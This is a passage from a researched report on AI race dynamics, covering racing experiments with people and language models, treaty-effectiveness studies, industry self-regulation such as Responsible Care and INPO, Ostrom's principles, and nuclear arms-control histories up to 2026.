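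The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. In the 60 per cent treatment, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk. The loser kept the points from each round and faced no risk.

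Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often with a 90 per cent maximum than with a 60 per cent one, and they expected each person's attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both treatments, compared with 64 per cent in a 10 per cent treatment that the researchers added later. The danger therefore made some difference, but the researchers detected no effect from raising it from 60 to 90 per cent.

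The payoffs may explain this better than indifference to danger does. Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. In a nine-round race, a player who chooses Unsafe just once against such a rival wins outright and collects 110.4 points, with a setback risk of 6.7 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment and 10 per cent in the 90 per cent treatment. The expected payoff is about 103 points in the first treatment and 99 in the second, so the two are almost the same for a player who only wants to edge ahead of a Safe rival.

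Since the planned comparisons had found nothing, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen it, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. People whose first choice was Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it again later.

This association suggests, but does not prove, that players reciprocate. The researchers' preplanned regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In it, the estimated effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the race, so the researchers caution against treating the association as the effect of one move on the next.

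The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

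The rules also give a losing player a reason to choose Unsafe. Only winners can suffer a setback, so someone who expects to lose gives up points by choosing Safe and gets no protection in return. Domingos and Han interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind, but a calm player with no hope of catching up would behave the same way.

In the experiment, a player's recklessness could ruin only that player, and a setback for the winner did not harm the loser. The experiment therefore does not test whether people race when doing so risks a shared catastrophe, which is the central question for advanced AI. Its results cannot show which model is right: Tan's, in which a shared disaster restrains nobody, or Fudenberg and Koh's, in which it can restrain both firms. A direct test would combine the race with Milinski's rule that everyone loses together.

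The researchers also did not include a treatment without a rival, so they cannot say how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. They suggest that transparency, monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown might interrupt a spiral of Unsafe moves, and propose testing these in later experiments.

Han's earlier work on safety rules assumed that developers imitate whoever is doing better. Applied to this game with fairly strong imitation, the same method predicts Unsafe play in 98 per cent of choices at a maximum risk of 60 per cent, and in 2 per cent at a maximum of 90. Real players' choices hardly differed between the two risk levels. Domingos and Han could match the data only by making imitation very weak and random changes of strategy frequent. Such models draw sharp boundaries between conditions in which developers are careful and conditions in which they are not, and these boundaries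 are therefore likely to be much more blurred in practice.

### Language models in the same race

Language models can play thousands of races cheaply, so researchers have begun to use them as players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, ran the same game with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for five of the models, with 20 players in each cell, alongside the human figures from the second round on.

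| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The AI models behave too differently in a race for one description to fit them all. GPT-5.4 nano comes close to the human averages, while GPT-5 nano is cautious whatever the risk. The Gemini models respond to the risk more than people do. Pham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 separately, and it chose Unsafe in nearly every decision at low risk and in almost none at high risk.

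Different behaviour can also produce similar averages. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 records of the first five rounds into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, Claude Opus 5 used two, and 95 per cent of GPT-5 nano's records fell into three. A statistical model that predicted people's next moves relied most heavily on the rival's last move, which accounted for 48 per cent of its predictive weight. The figure was 4 per cent for GPT-5 nano and 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

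The difference in variety is less surprising than the title suggests, because the human sample contains 340 different people, while each model's sample contains 60 runs of one system. It might be fairer to compare one model with one person who plays 60 times, or many different models with many people.

Pham and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether a model that returns a valid move understands the game. They tested this in detail only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with openly available weights. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Larger models may well do better, but the test does not show that the seven models in the main comparison followed the race.

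Wording also had large effects. The researchers replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the small model several stories about the same game. Six of the stories changed its choices, compared with a neutral description, when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. In a separate experiment with larger models, the researchers added a line describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, measured willingness to take risks was almost unrelated to Unsafe play.

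A researcher who uses language models to predict how companies will race may therefore mostly be measuring the effect of the prompt. The models could still help find ambiguities in a game's rules before people play it. If a company or a ministry let such a model recommend strategic moves, the choice of model and a sentence in the instructions could affect its advice more than the size of the danger does.

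### Acting out a race

Role-playing exercises include secrecy, domestic politics and open-ended bargaining, which simple games leave out. In Intelligence Rising, the best-known such exercise about AI, teams play governments and technology companies in an imagined future. They invest in research, adopt policies and negotiate, and facilitators decide the results of their moves.

Drawing on facilitators' recollections, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2025) described 43 of these games, played over four years, in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. Players often reached international agreements, which often came under strain. Races destabilised the simulated world, weak cybersecurity affected who was ahead, and unexpected crises could change a game's direction.

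These observations do not measure how likely these outcomes are in reality. The designers decided in advance that AI could become extremely powerful, and the facilitators judged which gambles succeeded. People who sign up for an exercise about the dangers of AI may be unusually interested in preventing them. No comparison group played without the race, so the exercise cannot isolate the race's effect.

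Role-play is better at revealing possibilities that a modeller has not considered. Suppose a team discovers that an agreed pause collapses because nobody has settled who rules on a suspected violation. One game is enough to reveal this gap in the draft, and negotiators can fill it without knowing how often it would have mattered. Officials who take part also practise decisions they may later have to make quickly, though the facilitators' recollections cannot show whether that practice improves the decisions.

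### From students to boards and cabinets

The obvious objection to all of these experiments is that the company boards, chief executives and heads of government who make the important decisions about AI and synthetic biology would behave differently from the participants. They have advisers, years of experience and far more than a £2 prize at stake.

Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) provides the best general evidence against the objection. It compared 162 pairs of experimental results, in which researchers had given the same treatment to political leaders or officials and to ordinary members of the public. The two groups usually responded in similar ways, and Kertzer concluded that political scientists overstate the difference between them. Few of these experiments involved anything like a technology race, but they make it harder to dismiss a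 result merely because the participants were students.

*The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (LeVeck et al., 2014) reports an experiment in which 102 policy and business leaders, with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy, played the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The leaders rejected low offers more often than students and the public did, and the more experienced leaders made higher demands. If heads of government behave the same way, an agreement that leaves a lagging country slightly better off than a race would, but still well behind, may fail even though both sides would gain from it, whereas most of the treaty models described earlier would predict acceptance.

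Larger stakes may have the opposite effect. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen and colleagues reported that villagers in north-east India almost stopped rejecting low offers when the sums were very large. The sums ranged from a small fraction of a month's income to many months' worth. A cabinet facing a real catastrophe might likewise accept an unfair bargain that it would refuse in an exercise. But the villagers were deciding only about their own money, whereas a government that accepts an unequal treaty may also have to answer to voters who resent it.

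Acting for other people can also change how leaders behave. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, 630 students at five German universities played versions of Milinski's game with a 90 per cent risk of loss. Some groups had 6 players, some had 18, and in a third arrangement the players elected representatives to decide for them. They tended to elect people who gave little. Those representatives held out, but the target could still be reached because fairer players made up most of the shortfall to avoid the disaster. If two governments both elect or promote hard bargainers, there may be no fair player to give way.

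These experiments are more useful for identifying pressures than for measuring them. Playing for real money under simple rules, people reciprocated, did better when they knew the threshold, and tended to wait for somebody else to pay, even without lobbyists or national rivals. It would be surprising if the same pressures did not affect boards and cabinets. But knowing that five of ten student groups met their target is almost no help in estimating the chance that two governments would meet theirs.

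## Statistical studies of treaties and industry self-regulation

Governments have signed more than 250,000 treaties, and many industries have written their own safety codes. Researchers can compare the states and firms that joined with those that did not, even where the stakes are too high for an experiment. But membership is not random. Members differ from non-members before they join, and those differences can be mistaken for effects of the agreement.

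### What treaties achieve on average

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only 82 gave enough detail to pool. The analysis covered 53 treaties, a co-author says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Membership of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour, while membership of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more.

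Differences in the data may explain some of the gap between trade and the other fields. The researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its margin of error, so a modest effect measured precisely can score higher than a large one measured imprecisely. Governments record trade flows every year, but wars are rare and states hide weapons programmes. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade have either failed or not yet been rigorously studied.

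Trade treaties also have a built-in remedy for violations. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions and can bring claims against one another, whereas a government gains nothing comparable when another government respects human rights. A country can also use tariffs to punish only the country that cheated, which it cannot do by threatening to resume an AI race, though this difference matters less when there are only two rivals.

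Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman use the term for provisions such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is compatible with the treaty models described earlier, in which monitoring is essential, because rivals in those models respond when they detect cheating. A treaty that requires reports but attaches no consequence to a bad one lacks that response.

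According to their protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the researchers planned the comparison by enforcement in advance, so it did not come from searching the data for patterns. The result is still a correlation, and governments that accept penalties may be the ones that already intended to comply. A clause that permits sanctions also does not guarantee that sanctions will work. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure* (2025), which pooled 37 studies of economic sanctions, notes that after almost four decades researchers still disagree about whether the main factors make sanctions more or less likely to succeed.

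Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to achieve less, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text until everyone can accept it. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, calls binding multilateral treaties the strongest tool for making every supplier of synthetic DNA screen its orders, since a supplier in any unregulated country could become a safe haven. But such a treaty needs nearly every state to join, and negotiations that large have produced the weakest results. An agreement among the few countries that can build the most advanced AI could avoid that problem, at least for a while.

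Studies also found larger effects when they measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating a treaty may change how governments behave. But the same pattern would appear if governments had already decided to do what the treaties required before they signed them.

### Promising what one would have done anyway

In the early 1990s, a group of scholars argued that states keep most of their international agreements, that punishment plays little part in this, and that most violations come from ambiguous wording or a lack of administrative capacity. They recommended clearer rules, technical help and more transparency. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states mostly comply but disagreed with these recommendations.

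Their analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

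A country's record of compliance with a treaty does not show how much the treaty changed its behaviour. Suppose two countries would each have cut their pollution by 9 per cent without a treaty. One promises a 10 per cent cut and delivers it, so it complies fully even though the treaty added only 1 percentage point. The other promises 40 per cent and delivers 25, so it breaks its promise even though the treaty added 16 points. Downs and colleagues call the gap between what a treaty requires and what a state would have done without it the "depth of cooperation". Scores that grade AI companies on whether they keep their promises have the same limitation, because a company can earn full marks by promising to run tests it already runs.

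Deeper agreements need heavier punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. In one example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, while the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of at most about 37 per cent. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and an interest rate of 5 per cent, but the pattern does not depend on them much. Countries can therefore comply very well with a lightly enforced treaty as long as it requires only small changes.

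The scholars they criticised had reasonable objections to punishment. It is expensive, strong countries can impose it on weak ones more easily than the reverse, and it can start a cycle of retaliation. They also thought transparency alone would deter cheating, since a violation brings less benefit when others are sure to discover it. Hoffman and colleagues' results give that idea little support. Still, some treaties may be shallow because states wanted only a little cooperation, rather than because they lacked the means to enforce a deeper treaty.

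A pause in AI development would be about as deep as agreements get, since the parties would be giving up work on which they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore poor evidence that they would comply with a pause.

### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty stop anyone?

Statisticians have studied the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) more closely than any other treaty on a dangerous technology. Few of its members have sought nuclear weapons, but this may be because countries that don't want them are more likely to join. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 90 have no interest in nuclear weapons and 10 are determined to build them. If 80 of the uninterested countries and 2 of the determined ones join a treaty, 2.4 per cent of members will pursue weapons, compared with 44 per cent of non-members, even though the treaty has not changed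 any country's decision.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a think-tank essay from CSIS, covers thirteen quantitative studies. Six found less proliferation among NPT members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few countries have built nuclear weapons, and governments conceal when their programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a few cases can change a study's conclusion.

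In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection. They used a range of characteristics to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, then matched country-years (one country in one year) that were similar except that one country was a member and the other was not. If the matching captures a government's interest in nuclear weapons, any remaining difference should come from membership.

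They estimated that a country outside the treaty has a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member.

Matching can only account for factors that researchers observe, and a government that wants nuclear weapons has strong reasons to hide it, so two countries that look identical in the data may have very different plans. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden factor would have to be large to reverse the direction of their result, though a weaker one could still shrink the effect considerably. CSIS considers their study the most credible statistical answer available, but thinks the question may be impossible to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty.

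Their comparison also measures the effect of membership in a world where the treaty exists. If the treaty made nuclear weapons harder to obtain or less respectable everywhere, it affected non-members too, and the gap between members and non-members understates the treaty's full effect.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) probably restrained some countries. This is compatible with the poor average for security treaties, since an average near zero can include a few successes. NPT members accept inspections, and powerful states have been willing to back the treaty with sanctions and the threat or use of force. Few treaties have that kind of support. The NPT also allowed five states, including the superpowers, to keep their weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain the countries leading in AI.

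### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public largely blamed the chemical industry as a whole, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

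Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Each company set its own goals, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

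King and Lenox followed about 1,500 firms with 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that American manufacturers must report to the government. Between 130 and 160 of the firms took part in Responsible Care, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with those expected of a facility its size in the same branch of the industry.

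Large firms, well-known firms and firms that mainly made chemicals were more likely to belong, as Olson's theory would predict, because they had the most to gain from a better industry reputation. Firms that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and in one of their two main analyses, members improved more slowly.

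The programme may not have caused the slower improvement. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that firms with stubborn pollution problems may have joined to learn from the others. They retested the programme using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining, they looked for circumstances that would push a firm to join without directly changing pollution at the plant being studied. For example, strict air-quality rules at a company's New Jersey plant might make the whole company more willing to join, but should not affect emissions at its Louisiana plant.

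After the correction, Responsible Care members' plants did no better than equivalent plants outside the programme, and in several versions of the analysis their air pollution was 7 to 9 per cent higher. A simple comparison would have made the programme look effective, because the toxicity-weighted air pollution of members' plants, relative to their size, fell by 11.8 per cent a year during the 1990s, compared with 2.6 per cent at other plants. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not spread to its sister plants, which is debatable. But two studies with different methods both found no benefit, which is fairly strong evidence that the programme did not reduce routine pollution.

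Neither study shows whether the programme made another Bhopal less likely. King and Lenox left accidents out because they are too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance. A company could improve its valves and alarms without changing its yearly emissions. The results also cover only the years before the programme introduced certification by outside auditors in 2002.

Membership may even have weakened the pressure on the worst firms. King and Lenox suggest that a common code can work as a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones when all of them have signed it. Penalties would help, but antitrust law often limits competitors' ability to punish one another.

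### Nuclear operators who depended on one another

American nuclear utilities went much further after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Industry leaders later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that within weeks of the accident many of them saw that they needed a way to help one another focus on safety. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced operators to inspect each plant. According to another NRC document, the utilities gave INPO the authority to press individual members to change because the conduct of any one member affected them all.

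Federal law had also made reactor owners financially dependent on one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, most of the money to compensate victims of a nuclear accident comes from premiums that reactor owners pay only after the accident. The total was about $9 billion at the time of *Senate Hearing 107-666*. If a hundred reactors shared this total equally, each would owe $90 million for a mistake at somebody else's plant. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, calls the arrangement a suicide pact. He adds that INPO membership is voluntary only in theory, because a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

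People disagree about why INPO works. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the personal involvement of chief executives and a harsh but private peer review, rather than federal authority or costly penalties. Yet King and Lenox report that INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Two referrals may be enough to make the threat credible. If executives believe that INPO will report them, most will fix the problem first, and an observer will see only discussions among peers. The private review and the regulator probably depend on each other.

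The evidence that INPO improved safety is weaker than INPO's reputation suggests. American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and over 90 per cent of the time by the late 2000s, but this measures reliability rather than safety, and many other things changed over those decades. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join such a programme at once, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. So although INPO seems to have worked, its effect is much harder to estimate statistically than that of Responsible Care, which seems to have failed.

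A disaster caused by one AI developer would probably lead to public anger at the whole industry and regulation of every company in it, as with nuclear utilities. A legislature could give developers a stronger shared interest in preventing disasters by making them insure one another. INPO's inspections would be harder to copy. American utilities in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so a visiting engineer from another utility was not a competitor for customers. An engineer from a rival AI company would be a competitor, so inspectors would have to come from outside the industry and would lack some of the expertise that made INPO's reviews useful.

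### Ostrom's principles

Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared resources led her to more hopeful conclusions. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common alpine pasture than he could feed over the winter. Villagers could check whether a neighbour was complying because they could count his cows and knew roughly how much hay he had. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted for generations with ones that had failed, and proposed eight principles that the lasting ones tended to share.

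| Ostrom's principle | Among a few rival AI developers or governments |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource and where it ends | Feasible while few organisations can train the most capable models |
| Rules that fit local conditions and match costs to benefits | Difficult, since leaders and laggards want different terms |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | Easy for a small group, though the public is left out |
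| Monitors are users or answer to them | Difficult, because inspectors may learn secrets |
| Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences | Suitable only for breaches that do reversible harm |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Feasible, and valuable when an alarm may be false |
| Higher authorities respect the users' right to organise | For companies, depends on antitrust law |
| In large systems, layers of rules nested inside one another | Feasible: company rules within national law within a treaty |

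In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás analysed 91 studies and found the principles well supported. They also split three of the principles in two, for instance separating monitoring of the users from monitoring of the resource's condition. A village can do both by counting cows and looking at the grass. In an AI agreement, counting chips is a ready counterpart to monitoring the users, but there is no ready counterpart to monitoring the condition of the resource.

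The review takes its cases from earlier studies, mostly of small, local resources. It also cannot fully separate cause from effect, because neighbours who already trust one another find it easier both to write fair rules and to look after a pasture.

Of the conditions Ostrom describes, small numbers carry over best to AI, because there are few frontier developers, and stability carries over worst. A herder who expects his grandchildren to use the same pasture gives the future a lot of weight, whereas an AI company may believe that the next two years will decide everything. Graduated penalties also depend on the community being able to recover from a first offence, as the villagers of Törbel could from overgrazing. Ostrom's principles are therefore a better guide to governing routine conduct, such as testing and incident reports, than to preventing a single irreversible act.

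### Rare disasters and fast technologies

Averages are most informative when the outcome is common, but the outcomes that matter most here are rare. Even if the chance of disaster were 9.5 per cent every year, there would be a 5 per cent chance of going thirty years without one. Thirty years without a disaster under a treaty would therefore be weak evidence that it had reduced the danger to an acceptable level. Researchers instead measure things like emissions or reactor downtime, and have to hope that these are correlated with the risk of catastrophe.

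The typical member can also become safer while the overall danger grows. Suppose that fifty laboratories each have a 0.1 per cent chance per year of releasing a dangerous pathogen. The chance of at least one release is then 4.9 per cent. If a safety code halves the risk at forty-nine of them, but riskier work at the fiftieth raises its risk to 5 per cent, the overall chance rises to 7.3 per cent. A study could truthfully report that 98 per cent of laboratories had become safer. When a single actor can cause the harm, researchers need to know about the riskiest member, which is also the least likely to join a voluntary programme or answer a survey.

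Statistical studies also take time. King and Lenox published their results in 2000, eleven years after Responsible Care began, and chemical plants had changed only gradually in the meantime. On the same schedule, a study of safety commitments that AI companies made in 2026 would appear in 2037 and describe how well those commitments had governed systems no longer in use.

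## Case histories: nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and ozone

A case history can show who cheated on an agreement, how others found out and what happened to the cheat, which statistical averages leave out. The cases can be compared on five questions: how many actors could defect, what they stood to gain, whether others could detect it, whether a substitute existed for what was given up, and what penalty followed.

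### The plan to abolish the bomb

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed to a new United Nations commission that an international authority take control of atomic energy everywhere. Most of the plan came from a government report named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to OSTI's *international control*, an official American history, that report deliberately left out enforcement because penalties would have suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto in the Security Council. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its own bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build one.

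Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His draft convention would have banned atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months (nuremberg.media, *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR*, 2021). The Soviet proposals at first contained nothing about international inspection.

Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Suppose each valued mutual disarmament at 3, an arms race at 1 and being the only one without the bomb at 0. Moscow would then accept Baruch's sequence only if it thought the chance that Washington would later disarm was above one third. Washington would accept Gromyko's sequence only if it thought the chance that Moscow was not secretly building a bomb was also above one third. But if Stalin valued a world in which both countries had the bomb at more than 3, he would have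 rejected Baruch's sequence even if he were certain that Washington would disarm.

The veto was a separate obstacle. Baruch wanted a simple majority to decide on penalties, but the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto, according to *The Manhattan Project*. When the commission voted at the end of 1946, ten members supported Baruch's proposals and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. With only one ally on the commission, the Soviet Union had good reason to fear punishment by majority. It could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

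Baruch's terms probably made failure more certain without being the main reason for it. Acheson and Lilienthal both disliked his changes, and Moscow did shift its position a little. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, describes how a Soviet scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that his side looked as if it opposed verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the documents are just as consistent with a government that wanted to look reasonable while it caught up. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. That is one man's recollection, but it fits the crash programme.

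### Forty countries that could have built one

In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade. By the count Stafford and Trager use, about 40 countries can build nuclear weapons and nine have done so.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and in return get help with civilian nuclear power. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Almost every state has joined the treaty.

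Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the first promise by measuring and sealing nuclear material and comparing their measurements with each country's records. They aim to detect whether enough material for a bomb is missing before anyone could build one with it. This works only for material they know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member in good standing, had run a secret enrichment programme alongside its declared sites. The agency responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it.

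Countries gave up nuclear weapons or weapons programs for different reasons. Sweden dropped its research after concluding that a bomb would make it less safe. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from the United States, which protected both. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them as the Cold War ended and its government prepared to give up white rule. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only afterwards. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet weapons on their soil to Russia in the 1990s in return for security assurances, which did not protect Ukraine. Stafford and Trager credit civilian nuclear assistance with helping to persuade Egypt and Ukraine, but accept that allies' protection also mattered.

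India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, but inspectors found discrepancies in its accounts in 1992. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The sanctions that followed have not made it give up its weapons. The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal* reports an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that the arsenal grew from 50 to 60 warheads in the year to January 2026. India faced sanctions after its 1998 tests, but in 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to trade with it even though it had still not joined the treaty. A country that expected to withstand sanctions for ten years could reasonably have given them less weight.

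Iran is the current test of the safeguards. The text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) describes what happened in 2025. On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

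Before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains some 264 kilograms of the fissile isotope, enough for about ten bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) yardstick of 25 kilograms each. Nobody outside Iran can say where the uranium is. By November 2026 inspectors had returned to the Bushehr power plant but to none of the other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, and the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September. At the board's November meeting, four Western governments accused Tehran of "stonewalling", as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

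The agency has not found that Iran diverted the material, but it can no longer check, partly because of the bombing that punished the violation. Proposals to deter AI rivals by sabotaging their projects could have the same effect, since a government under attack is unlikely to keep letting inspectors into its data centres.

The NPT's obligations remain in force, but its review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed text. Goodman, in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026), blames a deadlock over Iran. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already dropped a direct call for Russia and the United States to start talks on their arsenals.

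### Limits on the two largest arsenals

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to cap their long-range missiles in 1972. The caps allowed both sides to keep building in other ways, and the world's stock of warheads went on rising to about 70,000 in 1986. SIPRI estimates that the stock had fallen to 12,187 by January 2026, a drop of more than four fifths.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers in total, deployed or not. Satellite images can show silos and submarines but not how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty also provided for data exchanges and inspections. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped sending data.

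Russia nevertheless stayed near the limits. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, reports that American officials used satellites and other remote methods to assess Russia's compliance. They found no large-scale activity above the limits, though Russia may have exceeded the warhead cap by a small number during parts of 2024. The loss of inspectors left this uncertain, but with a cap of 1,550 warheads the uncertainty was tolerable, since neither side could win a war with a few dozen more.

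Stafford and Trager contrast nuclear weapons with AI. Once each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, another warhead adds little, so a race can stop. Improving an AI system, however, may keep bringing its owner more money and perhaps more power over rivals, so a small violation of an agreement could matter much more.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its main limits for another year, without verification. FAS says that President Trump apparently never responded, but *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) says that he turned the offer down. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty". *The End of New START and What's Next?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes this remark but expresses little hope. On 19 November, Trump met the Russian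 and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen, and they agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to hold dialogue on nuclear risks*. Negotiations on new limits had not begun by December. China, which has about 620 warheads compared with more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States, refuses to join disarmament talks for now.

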